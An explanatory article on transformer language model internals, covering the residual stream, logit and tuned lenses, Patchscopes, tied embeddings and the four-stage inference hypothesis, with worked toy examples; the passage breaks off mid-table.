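# Stages of inference in transformer language models and the inner vocabulary hypothesis

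## How a language model turns tokens into a prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next piece of text a probability. The input passes through dozens of layers before the model makes its prediction. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96. Training adjusts every layer but scores only the final prediction, so researchers have to run experiments on the trained model to find out what the layers in between hold.

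Much of that work relies on two ideas. The first is that the layers fall into stages of inference, which are runs of consecutive layers that serve the same function. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed four such stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The second is that the middle layers use an inner vocabulary, a set of items that differs from the words and word pieces the model can output. Both are claims about how a vector, a list of numbers, changes as it passes through the model.

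### From text to vectors

A good model continues the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Before it makes that prediction, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the pieces that make up the model's fixed vocabulary. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, *From Tokens to Words*, 2024). The vocabulary has 32,000 entries in Meta's Llama-2-7b and 128,000 in its Llama-3-8b. "Eiffel" is rare enough to be split into "E", "iff" and "el", so the five words become seven tokens.

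The tokenizer splits text without regard to meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" becomes two tokens when capitalized and four when lowercase.

Each token has its own row in a table of numbers, the embedding matrix W_E. The model looks up the rows for the seven tokens and uses them as its starting vectors. Each vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

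### The residual stream

From here on, the model keeps one vector at each of the seven positions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer computes something from the stream ("reads" it) and adds the result back ("writes" to it). A layer has two parts.

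The attention part moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. At the position of "in", a head multiplies the vector by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at "in" and the six earlier positions by another matrix to get keys. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and rescales the results into weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the seven vectors, passes the sum through further learned matrices, and writes the result to the stream at "in". A head with most of its weight on "Tower" carries information about the tower to the position where the model makes its prediction.

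Attention heads can use information only from the current and earlier positions, so at "E" the model cannot yet take "Tower" into account. Information about a whole name therefore tends to collect at its last token. Feucht and colleagues make the same point about the Space Needle, since "Space" alone could begin "Space Jam".

The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The intermediate numbers are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pattern detector with a fixed output vector. The more strongly the neuron responds to its pattern, the more of that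 vector the MLP adds to the stream.

With h_l for the vector at one position after layer l, the whole layer comes to:

h_l = h_(l-1) + Attn_l + MLP_l

The attention term depends on the previous layer's vectors at this and earlier positions, and the MLP term depends on h_(l-1) + Attn_l. (In Pythia, a family of research models, the two parts run in parallel and both start from h_(l-1).) Each part first normalizes its input, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. Since the equation applies at every layer, the stream after any layer is the starting embedding plus every update so far, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes it.

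### Reading out the prediction

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the final position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the output vocabulary. The dot product of the vector with a token's row is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

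Two dimensions and three tokens are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the normalized final vector be (2, 0.5).

| Token | Row of W_U | Score | e to the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 | 54.6 | 0.79 |
| London | (0, 2) | 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| the | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.18 |

"Paris" gets the highest probability because the vector points in almost the same direction as its row. The software running the model then picks a token, often by sampling according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

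Because multiplication by W_U is linear, a token's score can also be split into contributions from the vectors that were added together. Ignoring normalization, suppose the vector was (0.5, 0.5) before the last layer, the layer's attention added (1, 0), and its MLP added (0.5, 0). Of the 4 points for "Paris", 1 then comes from the earlier vector, 2 from attention and 1 from the MLP. Ferrando and colleagues call this kind of breakdown direct logit attribution.

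### Why every layer looks readable

W_U can also be applied one layer early. The vector (0.5, 0.5) gives all three tokens a score of 1, so each gets a third of the probability. Adding the attention output changes the scores to 3, 1 and 2, and "Paris" now has the highest score. This looks like a prediction forming. The same multiplication works at any depth because every layer's vector has the same width and belongs to the same running sum.

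According to *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), an "exciting consequence" of the residual stream view is that one can project the vector at every layer as if it were the last layer's output. Reading an earlier layer this way is called the logit lens. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the stream keeps the coordinate axes of the embedding space throughout, so the layers trace a path through a space of tokens.

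This reasoning has a gap, though, because an early layer may not write "Paris" along the direction that W_U uses for "Paris". Addition guarantees only that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Later layers apply their own learned matrices to the stream, so they can use information in another direction just as well, provided one of them moves it into the output direction before the end.

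Suppose a middle layer holds (−0.5, 2), which is the final vector (2, 0.5) after a quarter turn. It carries the same information, but W_U gives it scores of −1 for "Paris", 4 for "London" and 1.5 for "the", so an observer would wrongly conclude that the model favoured London. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, identifies the use of the same coordinates in all layers as the logit lens's central assumption. The assumption could also fail because other layers have spare dimensions in which to store information. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions.

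Some large models of 2026 no longer use a plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream several times the usual width. In such designs, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), the model keeps several parallel vectors at each position, merges them into one for each layer to work on, and spreads the layer's output back across them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) instead reports using attention residuals, in which each layer receives a weighted mix of earlier outputs, with weights that vary from token to token. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the model learns which earlier outputs to draw on instead of always adding them all equally. Such a model has no single running total to multiply by W_U. The classic experiments on stages used GPT-2 and Pythia models, which do have one, and it is an open question how much of what they found applies to the newer designs.

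### Tied and untied embeddings

W_E and W_U each hold one vector per token, and some developers use a single matrix for both, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma among the models with tied embeddings, and Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among those without. Alibaba's Qwen3 family uses tied embeddings in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separate ones in models of 8 billion or more. Tying reduces memory use substantially in small models but only slightly in large ones.

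The embedding and the unembedding matrix W_U serve quite different purposes. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which multiplies a token's embedding by W_U. At best, this model can predict which token tends to follow the current one. The embedding of "Barack" should therefore score highly against the output row for "Obama", not the row for "Barack". So W_U is not the inverse of the embedding, although the name "unembedding" suggests it is.

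In the untied version of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between a token's input vector and its output vector. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. The best linear map from one set of vectors to the other raised the figure only to 0.574. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also reports that the two sets are largely orthogonal in several untied models. Such a model therefore uses different coordinates at its input and output, and its layers must convert from one to the other somewhere in between.

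When one matrix handles both input and output, training shapes it mainly for output. After linear alignment, the matrix of a tied OLMo-1B had a similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 to its input matrix. The two runs used different versions of the training data, so the comparison is imperfect. But Lopardo and colleagues also found a cause of the bias. Early in training, the matrix receives much larger corrections from the output side than from the input side, and scaling up the input side's corrections reduced the bias.

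Tied embeddings can mislead anyone reading early layers. If the toy model above had tied embeddings, the input token "Paris" would start out as (2, 0), and applying W_U would give "Paris" the top score because it was the input, before the model had made any prediction.

### The experimental tools

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a layer's vectors. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. Accuracy also depends on how researchers frame the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62 to 75% accurate at classifying stones as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying them as "mine" or "yours".

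Researchers find out what a model uses by changing something inside it and watching the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Patching takes an activation (any value the model computes) from one run and inserts it into another. For example, researchers might insert a vector from a run on "The Colosseum is in" into the Eiffel Tower run and see whether the model now outputs "Rome". Steering adds a chosen vector to the stream to shift the output, for instance from positive to negative sentiment. Ferrando and colleagues warn that using zeros or random noise can put the model in a state it would never reach on ordinary text, and the resulting damage is easy to mistake for proof that a component matters.

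The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far an intervention shifts the prediction. For an original distribution P and a changed one Q, it is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all tokens, which is zero only when the two are identical. In the toy example, removing the last attention output while holding the MLP's output fixed leaves (1, 0.5). The probability of "Paris" falls from 0.79 to 0.51, and the KL divergence is about 0.19.

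A feature is a property that a model's vectors encode. Researchers commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction, so moving a vector in that direction changes the property. The standard example comes from older word embeddings, where adding a male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The assumption works for many features, but not all. For example, Lee and colleagues cite work showing that days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

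### Three meanings of "inner vocabulary"

Researchers have not agreed on a name for the idea that middle layers work with something other than output tokens. Feucht and colleagues use the term "implicit vocabulary", and Kaplan and colleagues use "inner lexicon" or "latent vocabulary". *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an input space, a concept space and an output space, and Anthropic's 2026 paper uses the term "J-space". These terms are not synonyms, and "inner vocabulary" can mean at least three things.

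An "inner vocabulary" can mean the same items as the output vocabulary, in different coordinates. The middle layers would represent "Paris", "London" and "the", just as the output does, but along other directions, like the quarter-turned vector above. The right change of coordinates would then recover the output vocabulary, with no extra items.

An inner vocabulary can also mean a set of units other than tokens. The model receives "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", yet it may form one vector for the Eiffel Tower, which has no row in W_U. Feucht and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues both use whole words and names as the units. Feucht and colleagues also include idioms like "break a leg", whose meaning does not follow from their pieces.

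It can also refer to different content, namely concepts that are neither the input nor the next token. Between reading "Eiffel Tower" and predicting "Paris", a model might represent France, or the fact that the sentence calls for a place. The claim about the J-space is of this kind.

A model could have any one of these without the others. For example, "France" is an ordinary output token, so a middle layer could represent it in exactly the coordinates that W_U expects and still differ from the output in content. The choice of tool therefore matters. A lens that corrects the coordinates but ranks only single output tokens cannot show an entry for the Eiffel Tower, even if the model has one.

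## Reading a middle layer with the output vocabulary

A layer is readable in output tokens if some rule turns its vectors into tokens that make sense. Most such rules follow one formula, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) set out in *Patchscopes*:

p = softmax(W_U f(h))

Here h is the vector at one position after some layer, f is a function that prepares it for the unembedding matrix W_U, and p gives a probability for every token in the output vocabulary. Researchers call such a rule a lens, and lenses differ mainly in f. The function f can leave h unchanged, apply a trained map, or apply the layer's average linear effect on the final layer, as Anthropic's Jacobian lens does.

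"Make sense" also needs a definition, because softmax produces a top token even for a vector of random numbers. Often it means only that a person finds the top tokens plausible. Researchers can also compare p with the model's final prediction by counting how often the top tokens agree or by measuring the KL divergence. In a stricter, causal test, a change to h that moves the reading from "Paris" to "Rome" should also move the model's output from "Paris" to "Rome".

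### The logit lens

In the logit lens, f does nothing except apply the model's final normalization, so the scores before softmax are:

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U Norm(h_l)

The formula amounts to setting the updates from all later layers to zero (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*).

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and a stream 1,600 numbers wide. The test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right part of speech, and layers after that gave better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it first showed "million", but the model's final prediction was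 a comma (the correct word was "billion"). By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top.

nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late ones the output, with a gradual change between them. Instead, the reading after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input. An addendum to *interpreting GPT* qualifies this: the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257 tokens.

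The post gives two reasons to expect a middle layer to use the output's coordinates. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the existing coordinates alone is easy. GPT-style training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason rules out a model with rotated coordinates, and nostalgebraist notes that the lens would fail on such a model.

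Several later models were hard to read with the logit lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that kept the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. Its average probabilities over a large body of text differed from GPT-Neo's own by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differ by only 0.0068 bits.

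### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed correcting each layer's vector before reading it:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The square matrix A_l and the vector b_l define an affine map. The matrix can undo a change of coordinates. In the earlier example, the right matrix rotates (−0.5, 2) back a quarter turn to (2, 0.5), and "Paris" gets the top score again. The vector b_l makes up for the average of the updates that the logit lens drops.

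The researchers freeze the model, run it on ordinary text, and adjust A_l and b_l to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. Each layer has one map, which is the same for every input. Training starts from a map that changes nothing and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias towards particular tokens. A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, so the coordinates seem to change gradually with depth.

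*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives an example of what the tuned lens recovers. A model continues a passage containing "best of times" with "worst". The logit lens shows the relevant computation only in layers 9 to 11, and earlier layers look like noise. The tuned lens shows it six layers earlier, so in this case the noise came at least partly from a difference in coordinates.

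Lopardo and colleagues found that the early layers of OLMo-1B were harder to read with the output vocabulary when the input and output shared one matrix (tied embeddings), even though both ends of the model then used the same coordinates. They trained a tuned lens on each version of the model. At the input layer, the lens's prediction diverged from the model's final prediction by about 9.2 bits with tied embeddings and 7.0 bits with separate ones.

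### Using the model as its own reader

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced a method called Patchscopes, which replaces the simple map with a second run of a language model. The researchers run the model on a source text and copy one vector from a chosen layer. They then run the same model, or a different one, on a separate prompt and insert the vector at a placeholder. The remaining layers process the vector along with the rest of the prompt, and the researchers read the text the model generates.

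The prompt determines what researchers learn from the vector. To read off a predicted token, they use a prompt with a few random tokens, each repeated after an arrow, followed by the placeholder, so that the model tends to repeat whatever the vector represents. To look for a fact, they might take the vector for "States" from a sentence about the United States and insert it at the position of x in "The largest city in x". The method can also produce whole descriptions of people and places, which a list of single tokens cannot provide.

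In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the repetition prompt recovered the model's final top token more often from layer 10 onward than the logit lens or a tuned lens did. Every method did badly in the first ten layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted this tuned lens to reproduce the final layer's vector, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained the original to reproduce the final probabilities.

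The researchers also tested for facts and everyday knowledge in GPT-J, using twelve kinds of question. Patchscopes did significantly better than a linear probe on six of them. When the question was who runs a company as CEO, Patchscopes averaged 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. The scoring was lenient toward Patchscopes, though, because it counted a success if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens, for any choice of the layer that received the vector.

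### Reading the weights as tokens

W_U can also be applied to the model's weights, without any input text. Multiplying an MLP neuron's output vector by W_U shows which tokens the neuron promotes. In the toy model, a neuron with output vector (1, 0) scores 2 for "Paris", 0 for "London" and 1 for "the". If it fires with strength 0.5, it adds half of each score. An MLP's whole update is a sum of its neurons' contributions, so it can be read the same way. According to *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Geva and colleagues showed in 2022 that the output vectors of MLP neurons are interpretable when read this way.

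*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, by Dar, Geva and colleagues, extends the idea to all of a transformer's weights. Take an attention head that compares vectors x and y by computing xᵀMy, where M combines its query and key matrices. If the vectors are rewritten as token scores, W_U x and W_U y, then M becomes a table with one row and one column per token:

W_U M W_Uᵀ

Each entry in the table shows how strongly the head would attend from one token to another. For GPT-2 the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so people look only at the largest. The formula is approximate because it uses the transpose of W_U where an exact conversion would need an inverse, and because its derivation ignores biases and normalization.

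The paper's evidence is suggestive. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify movie reviews, the changes in its weights, read as tokens, translated into words that express opinions of films. They also used the token space to transfer a fine-tuned classifier's weights into another model that had never learned the task. In only 30% of cases did the resulting model classify reviews with 70% accuracy without further training.

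Reading a neuron's weights shows only its direct effect on the output. If a later layer rotates or cancels what the neuron writes, its actual effect differs. This matters most in the middle of the model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports that the outputs of individual units are legible under W_U near the two ends of the model but look like noise in the middle.

### From the current token to the next one

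At each position, the stream starts as the embedding of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) measures where this change happens. They applied the logit lens to every layer of Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and counted how often the top five tokens included the current token or the actual next token.

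Early layers matched the current token and late layers matched the next one. A stretch of layers in between had no meaningful match to either. In a passage containing "musical chord into the intensities", the position of "chord" read as "chord" up to layer 9, "chords" at layer 10, "itself" from layer 11 to 17, and "into" from layer 18 on. Other positions in the middle layers gave fragments of computer code such as "AnchorStyles" and "ReusableCell".

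Lys and colleagues also measured how similar each vector was to the embeddings of the two tokens. By this measure, the turn came around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern but turned at different depths. Even within one passage, the tokens did not all turn at the same layer.

This looks quite different from GPT-2, where the input token dropped out of the top ranks almost immediately. How long the input token stays readable evidently varies between models, and tied embeddings don't explain the difference, since both GPT-2 and Gemma have them. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, decoding with W_U may not recover the input token even when the vector is still that token's unmodified embedding.

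The researchers suspected that the leftover input token interferes with the prediction, so they trained small GPT-2-style models that shrink the stream at one layer before adding the update. Shrinking it at the first layer gave a consistent improvement. When the location was learned during training, it ended up at the last layer. The gains were small. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the learned version raised the score from 32.99 to 33.52. Neither location is near the middle, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the input token does harm at the turn itself.

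### What gibberish can mean

The gibberish from Gemma's middle layers could have several causes. An inner vocabulary is an attractive explanation because the vectors can no longer be read as the input and cannot yet be read as the output, so they may represent something else.

The vectors may encode ordinary output tokens in different coordinates, as in the "best of times" example. A tuned lens can detect this if a single affine map is enough to convert them back to the output coordinates.

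There may also be no prediction at that position yet. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the word "plasma" appears twice, both times after "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed it only in the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually high in the rankings throughout. Attention probably copied it forward late, in which case the earlier layers at the later position would not have contained it.

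A third possibility is that the layer represents something no single token expresses, such as the Eiffel Tower. Both lenses could then return only related or unrelated tokens, and the tuned lens is also trained to show only what helps predict the next token. Supporters of a richer inner vocabulary need this explanation, but the gibberish itself does not favour it over the others.

Hidden vectors often contain a few dimensions with very large values, which can also distort the reading. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found two such dimensions that appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of later layers. Suppose the toy vector had a third dimension, making it (2, 0.5, 20), and the row for "the" had 0.2 there while the other rows had 0. "The" would then score 6.5, while "Paris" would still score 4. Dividing the vector by its length shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so "the"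 would stay on top. If a later layer removes the 20, the model will still predict "Paris".

The lengths of W_U's rows also matter. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) proves that W_U divides the space of final vectors into one region per token, with boundaries that depend on both the lengths and the directions of the rows. Lopardo and colleagues found that in OLMo-1B a row's length varies with how common its token is. A vector in the wrong coordinates can therefore give certain tokens higher scores simply because their rows are long.

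The tuned lens tends to give common tokens and the logit lens rarer ones. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) sorted tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens gave one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. The logit lens gave mostly tokens from outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because that group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a failed reading will usually fall in it. "ReusableCell" in Gemma's middle layers may also be a failed reading.

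The tuned lens's preference for common tokens is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues regard these tokens as the model's first guesses, most of which later layers revise. But when a vector has no information about the next token, a lens trained to minimize KL divergence does best by outputting the overall token frequencies, even if the model has made no guess. To test whether training had caused the preference, the researchers retrained the lens with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. The preference for "the" therefore does not come simply from how often the lens saw it in training, but this does not show that the model uses "the" as a draft answer.

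### When a readable layer misleads

A sensible reading can also be wrong about what a layer represents. Suppose a layer represents the Eiffel Tower, but the model has not yet retrieved the city. A tuned lens is trained on many such vectors paired with a final prediction of "Paris", so its matrix can learn to map the landmark to the city. The lens will then show "Paris" at a layer that represents only the landmark. For the largest GPT-2, the matrix has 2.56 million parameters, enough to learn many such shortcuts.

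Belrose and colleagues reduced this risk by training the lens on the model's own predictions instead of correct answers, so learning facts that the model lacks would not improve the lens's training score. The lens can still compute in one step what the model computes over the next ten layers.

The problem is more obvious with Patchscopes, because the vector passes through model layers that can retrieve stored facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can add information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters. It compares Patchscopes and a trained alternative called LIT with a baseline that receives the original text but no internal vectors, using six kinds of factual question from earlier work, such as what a country's currency is.

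| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracies. If the text alone is enough, a correct answer of "dollar" does not show that the vector contained "dollar". The vector may have contained only "United States", and the reading model may have supplied "dollar". In a further experiment, Li and colleagues used reading models that had information the examined model lacked, and the descriptions often reflected that information.

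### What would validate a lens

Different lenses can give different readings of the same vector, and there is no known correct reading to check them against. Ma and Wolfinger argue that the model itself provides one. Their geometric lens takes a vector at some layer and runs the remaining layers with all attention to other positions switched off, so each head puts a weight of 1 on the vector's own position and 0 on the rest. The reading is the token the model outputs at the end.

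Without input from other positions, the rest of the network is a fixed function of a single vector. Every vector therefore leads to exactly one top token, which Ma and Wolfinger propose as the vector's true meaning. The tuned lens depends on its training text and Patchscopes depends on the wording of a prompt, but the geometric lens needs neither training text nor a prompt.

The researchers tested the geometric lens on prompts such as one that describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and then asks which city has the Louvre. The four models they tested usually answered with one of the two irrelevant cities. The researchers then counted how often each lens's reading at layer 20 was the correct city. For questions about Berlin, the geometric lens was right 49% of the time in Phi-2, compared with 13% for Patchscopes and 0% for the logit lens. Its advantage was much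 smaller on questions about Paris, where it scored 56% in Phi-2 against 55% for Patchscopes, and on questions about London in Gemma-2-9B it was right only 6% of the time. The comparison left out the tuned lens.

These results do not establish a ground truth, because a unique reading can still be wrong. The logit lens also gives a unique reading without training or prompts, and it often fails. The geometric lens also keeps all the later MLPs, which can retrieve facts. Once attention no longer brings in Lyon and Marseille, those MLPs might produce "Paris" from a vector that represents only the Louvre. The lens measures what output a vector would lead to if no more context arrived, which is useful but different from what the vector already contains. Because the lens always outputs a token from the output vocabulary, it could not reveal an inner item that has no such token.

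Interventions are a better test because they compare a lens with the model's behaviour. Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the stream that most affected the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then removed the same directions from the model. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they also checked whether the lens and the model's output changed in the same way. The tuned lens agreed with the output better than the logit lens did at every layer, but agreement for both was weaker in earlier layers, where an independent check is most needed.

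On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows the permitted answers becoming the top-ranked tokens at a certain depth, before the model chooses among them. Gupta and colleagues tested this by taking vectors from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and patching them into runs on questions with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the switch came at about the depth that the tuned lens had indicated. In Llama3-8B the depths did not match, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, among the top tokens.

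## The four-stage hypothesis and the experiments behind it

A lens translates what a layer holds. To find out what a layer contributes, researchers can remove it or run it out of order and see which predictions change. Lad and colleagues did both. They combined the results with measurements of attention, probes and individual neurons, and proposed that a language model works in four stages:

1. Detokenization: early layers merge word pieces into whole words and names.
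2. Feature engineering: the next layers work out properties of the text, such as which sense of a word applies.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many neurons together turn those properties into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening: the last few layers remove leftovers and settle the final probabilities.

The 2024 version of the paper covered GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, and a 2025 revision added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The 16 models have 12 to 48 layers and at most 6.9 billion parameters, so they are small by today's standards.

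### Deleting and swapping layers

In the deletion experiment, Lad and colleagues set one layer's output to zero, so the residual stream passes unchanged from the layer before to the layer after. In the swap experiment, they kept every layer but reversed the order of two adjacent ones, as in 1-2-4-3-5. Their detailed results cover every depth of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They ran the experiments without retraining the models, using a million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of training text.

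The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. That range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models' predictions had very high entropy, meaning the models spread probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Deleting or swapping the layers in between did little damage, and three standard benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

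Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Let f and g be the updates that two neighbouring layers compute from whatever vector they receive. Starting from a vector x, the three versions of the model produce:

- intact: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))
- swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))
- f deleted: x + g(x)

If neither layer depends on what the other adds, g(x + f(x)) equals g(x) and f(x + g(x)) equals f(x). The intact and swapped models then give the same result, but deletion still removes f(x). Lad and colleagues take the mild effect of swaps as a sign that some of the model's operations can run in either order.

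They also compared layers using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, regardless of rotation. In several models, the layers formed blocks of similar layers. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so some similarity is inevitable, and only the drops in similarity between blocks suggest separate stages.

### Detokenization

The hypothesis is that early layers combine pieces such as "E", "iff" and "el" into a representation of the whole name. Other researchers have studied this merging directly, while Lad and colleagues mostly looked at attention. They found that heads in early layers put much more of their attention on the few tokens just before the current one than heads in later layers do. Merging would require this, because the pieces of a word sit next to each other.

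They also found an attention head that seems to take part in the merging. They built 16-token sequences, some ending in a four-token word such as "shenanigans" or "circumnavigate". At the word's last token, one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B attended most strongly to the word's first token. The head showed no such pattern when the last four tokens did not form a word.

Attention to nearby tokens is weak evidence on its own that a model is merging them, because handling grammar and punctuation also requires information about adjacent words. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found neurons that respond only to the previous token, for instance to whether it contains a comma. These neurons depend on local attention but don't merge tokens, and they were most common in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 medium.

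The collapse after deleting the first layer is ambiguous too. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding that converts each token's vector into the coordinates the rest of the model uses. They describe it as a function of the current token only, although its attention heads can also use earlier tokens. If the layer mainly converts coordinates, the later layers can't identify the current token without it. The model would then fail before any merging could start, so the failure isn't evidence for or against merging.

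Other findings fit the idea of an extended embedding. In the first two layers of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that each fire for one token, often with several nearly identical neurons for the same token. They concluded that the model uses these neurons to store more about each token than the embedding can hold. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) applies the four stages to models that make predictions from tables of data. Removing early layers did little harm to the models with better input encoders, as one would expect if early layers finish encoding the input.

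### Feature engineering

Lad and colleagues tested where a model processes word meaning by using pairs of sentences that contained the same word, such as one with "the river bank" and one with "the robbed bank". At each layer, they trained a linear probe to classify whether the word had the same sense in both. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle of the model and then fell.

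The logit lens's predictions kept a high entropy over the same early and middle layers, and they moved steadily towards the model's final prediction only from about the midpoint. Lad and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold meaningful features that the model has not yet used to choose a token.

The swap experiments hint at how the features develop. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, the researchers compared an MLP's output in its normal place with its output after a swap. Around this stage, when an MLP ran one place early, its output was closer to the usual output of the MLP it had replaced than to its own. An MLP's output therefore depends partly on how far the stream has developed, as one would expect if neighbouring layers take successive steps in the same gradual refinement.

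The logit lens may have missed progress made in other coordinates, though, as it did in the "best of times" example.

A decline in probe accuracy after the midpoint shows that the word's sense is harder to extract with a linear probe, but the model could still have the information and use it. Word sense is also only one kind of feature. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms across the whole depth of GPT-2 medium, so not all features belong to a middle stage.

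### Prediction ensembling

The evidence for a third stage comes largely from neurons that favour particular output tokens. Gurnee and colleagues read each neuron's output vector with W_U and sort the neurons by the shape of the resulting list of numbers, one per token. For numbers s with mean μ and standard deviation σ, two statistics describe the shape:

skew = average of ((s − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((s − μ)/σ)⁴

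A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens get an effect far from the average, and the sign of the skew tells whether those tokens go up or down. With an invented vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, three simple neurons would have these values:

| Neuron | Effect on scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
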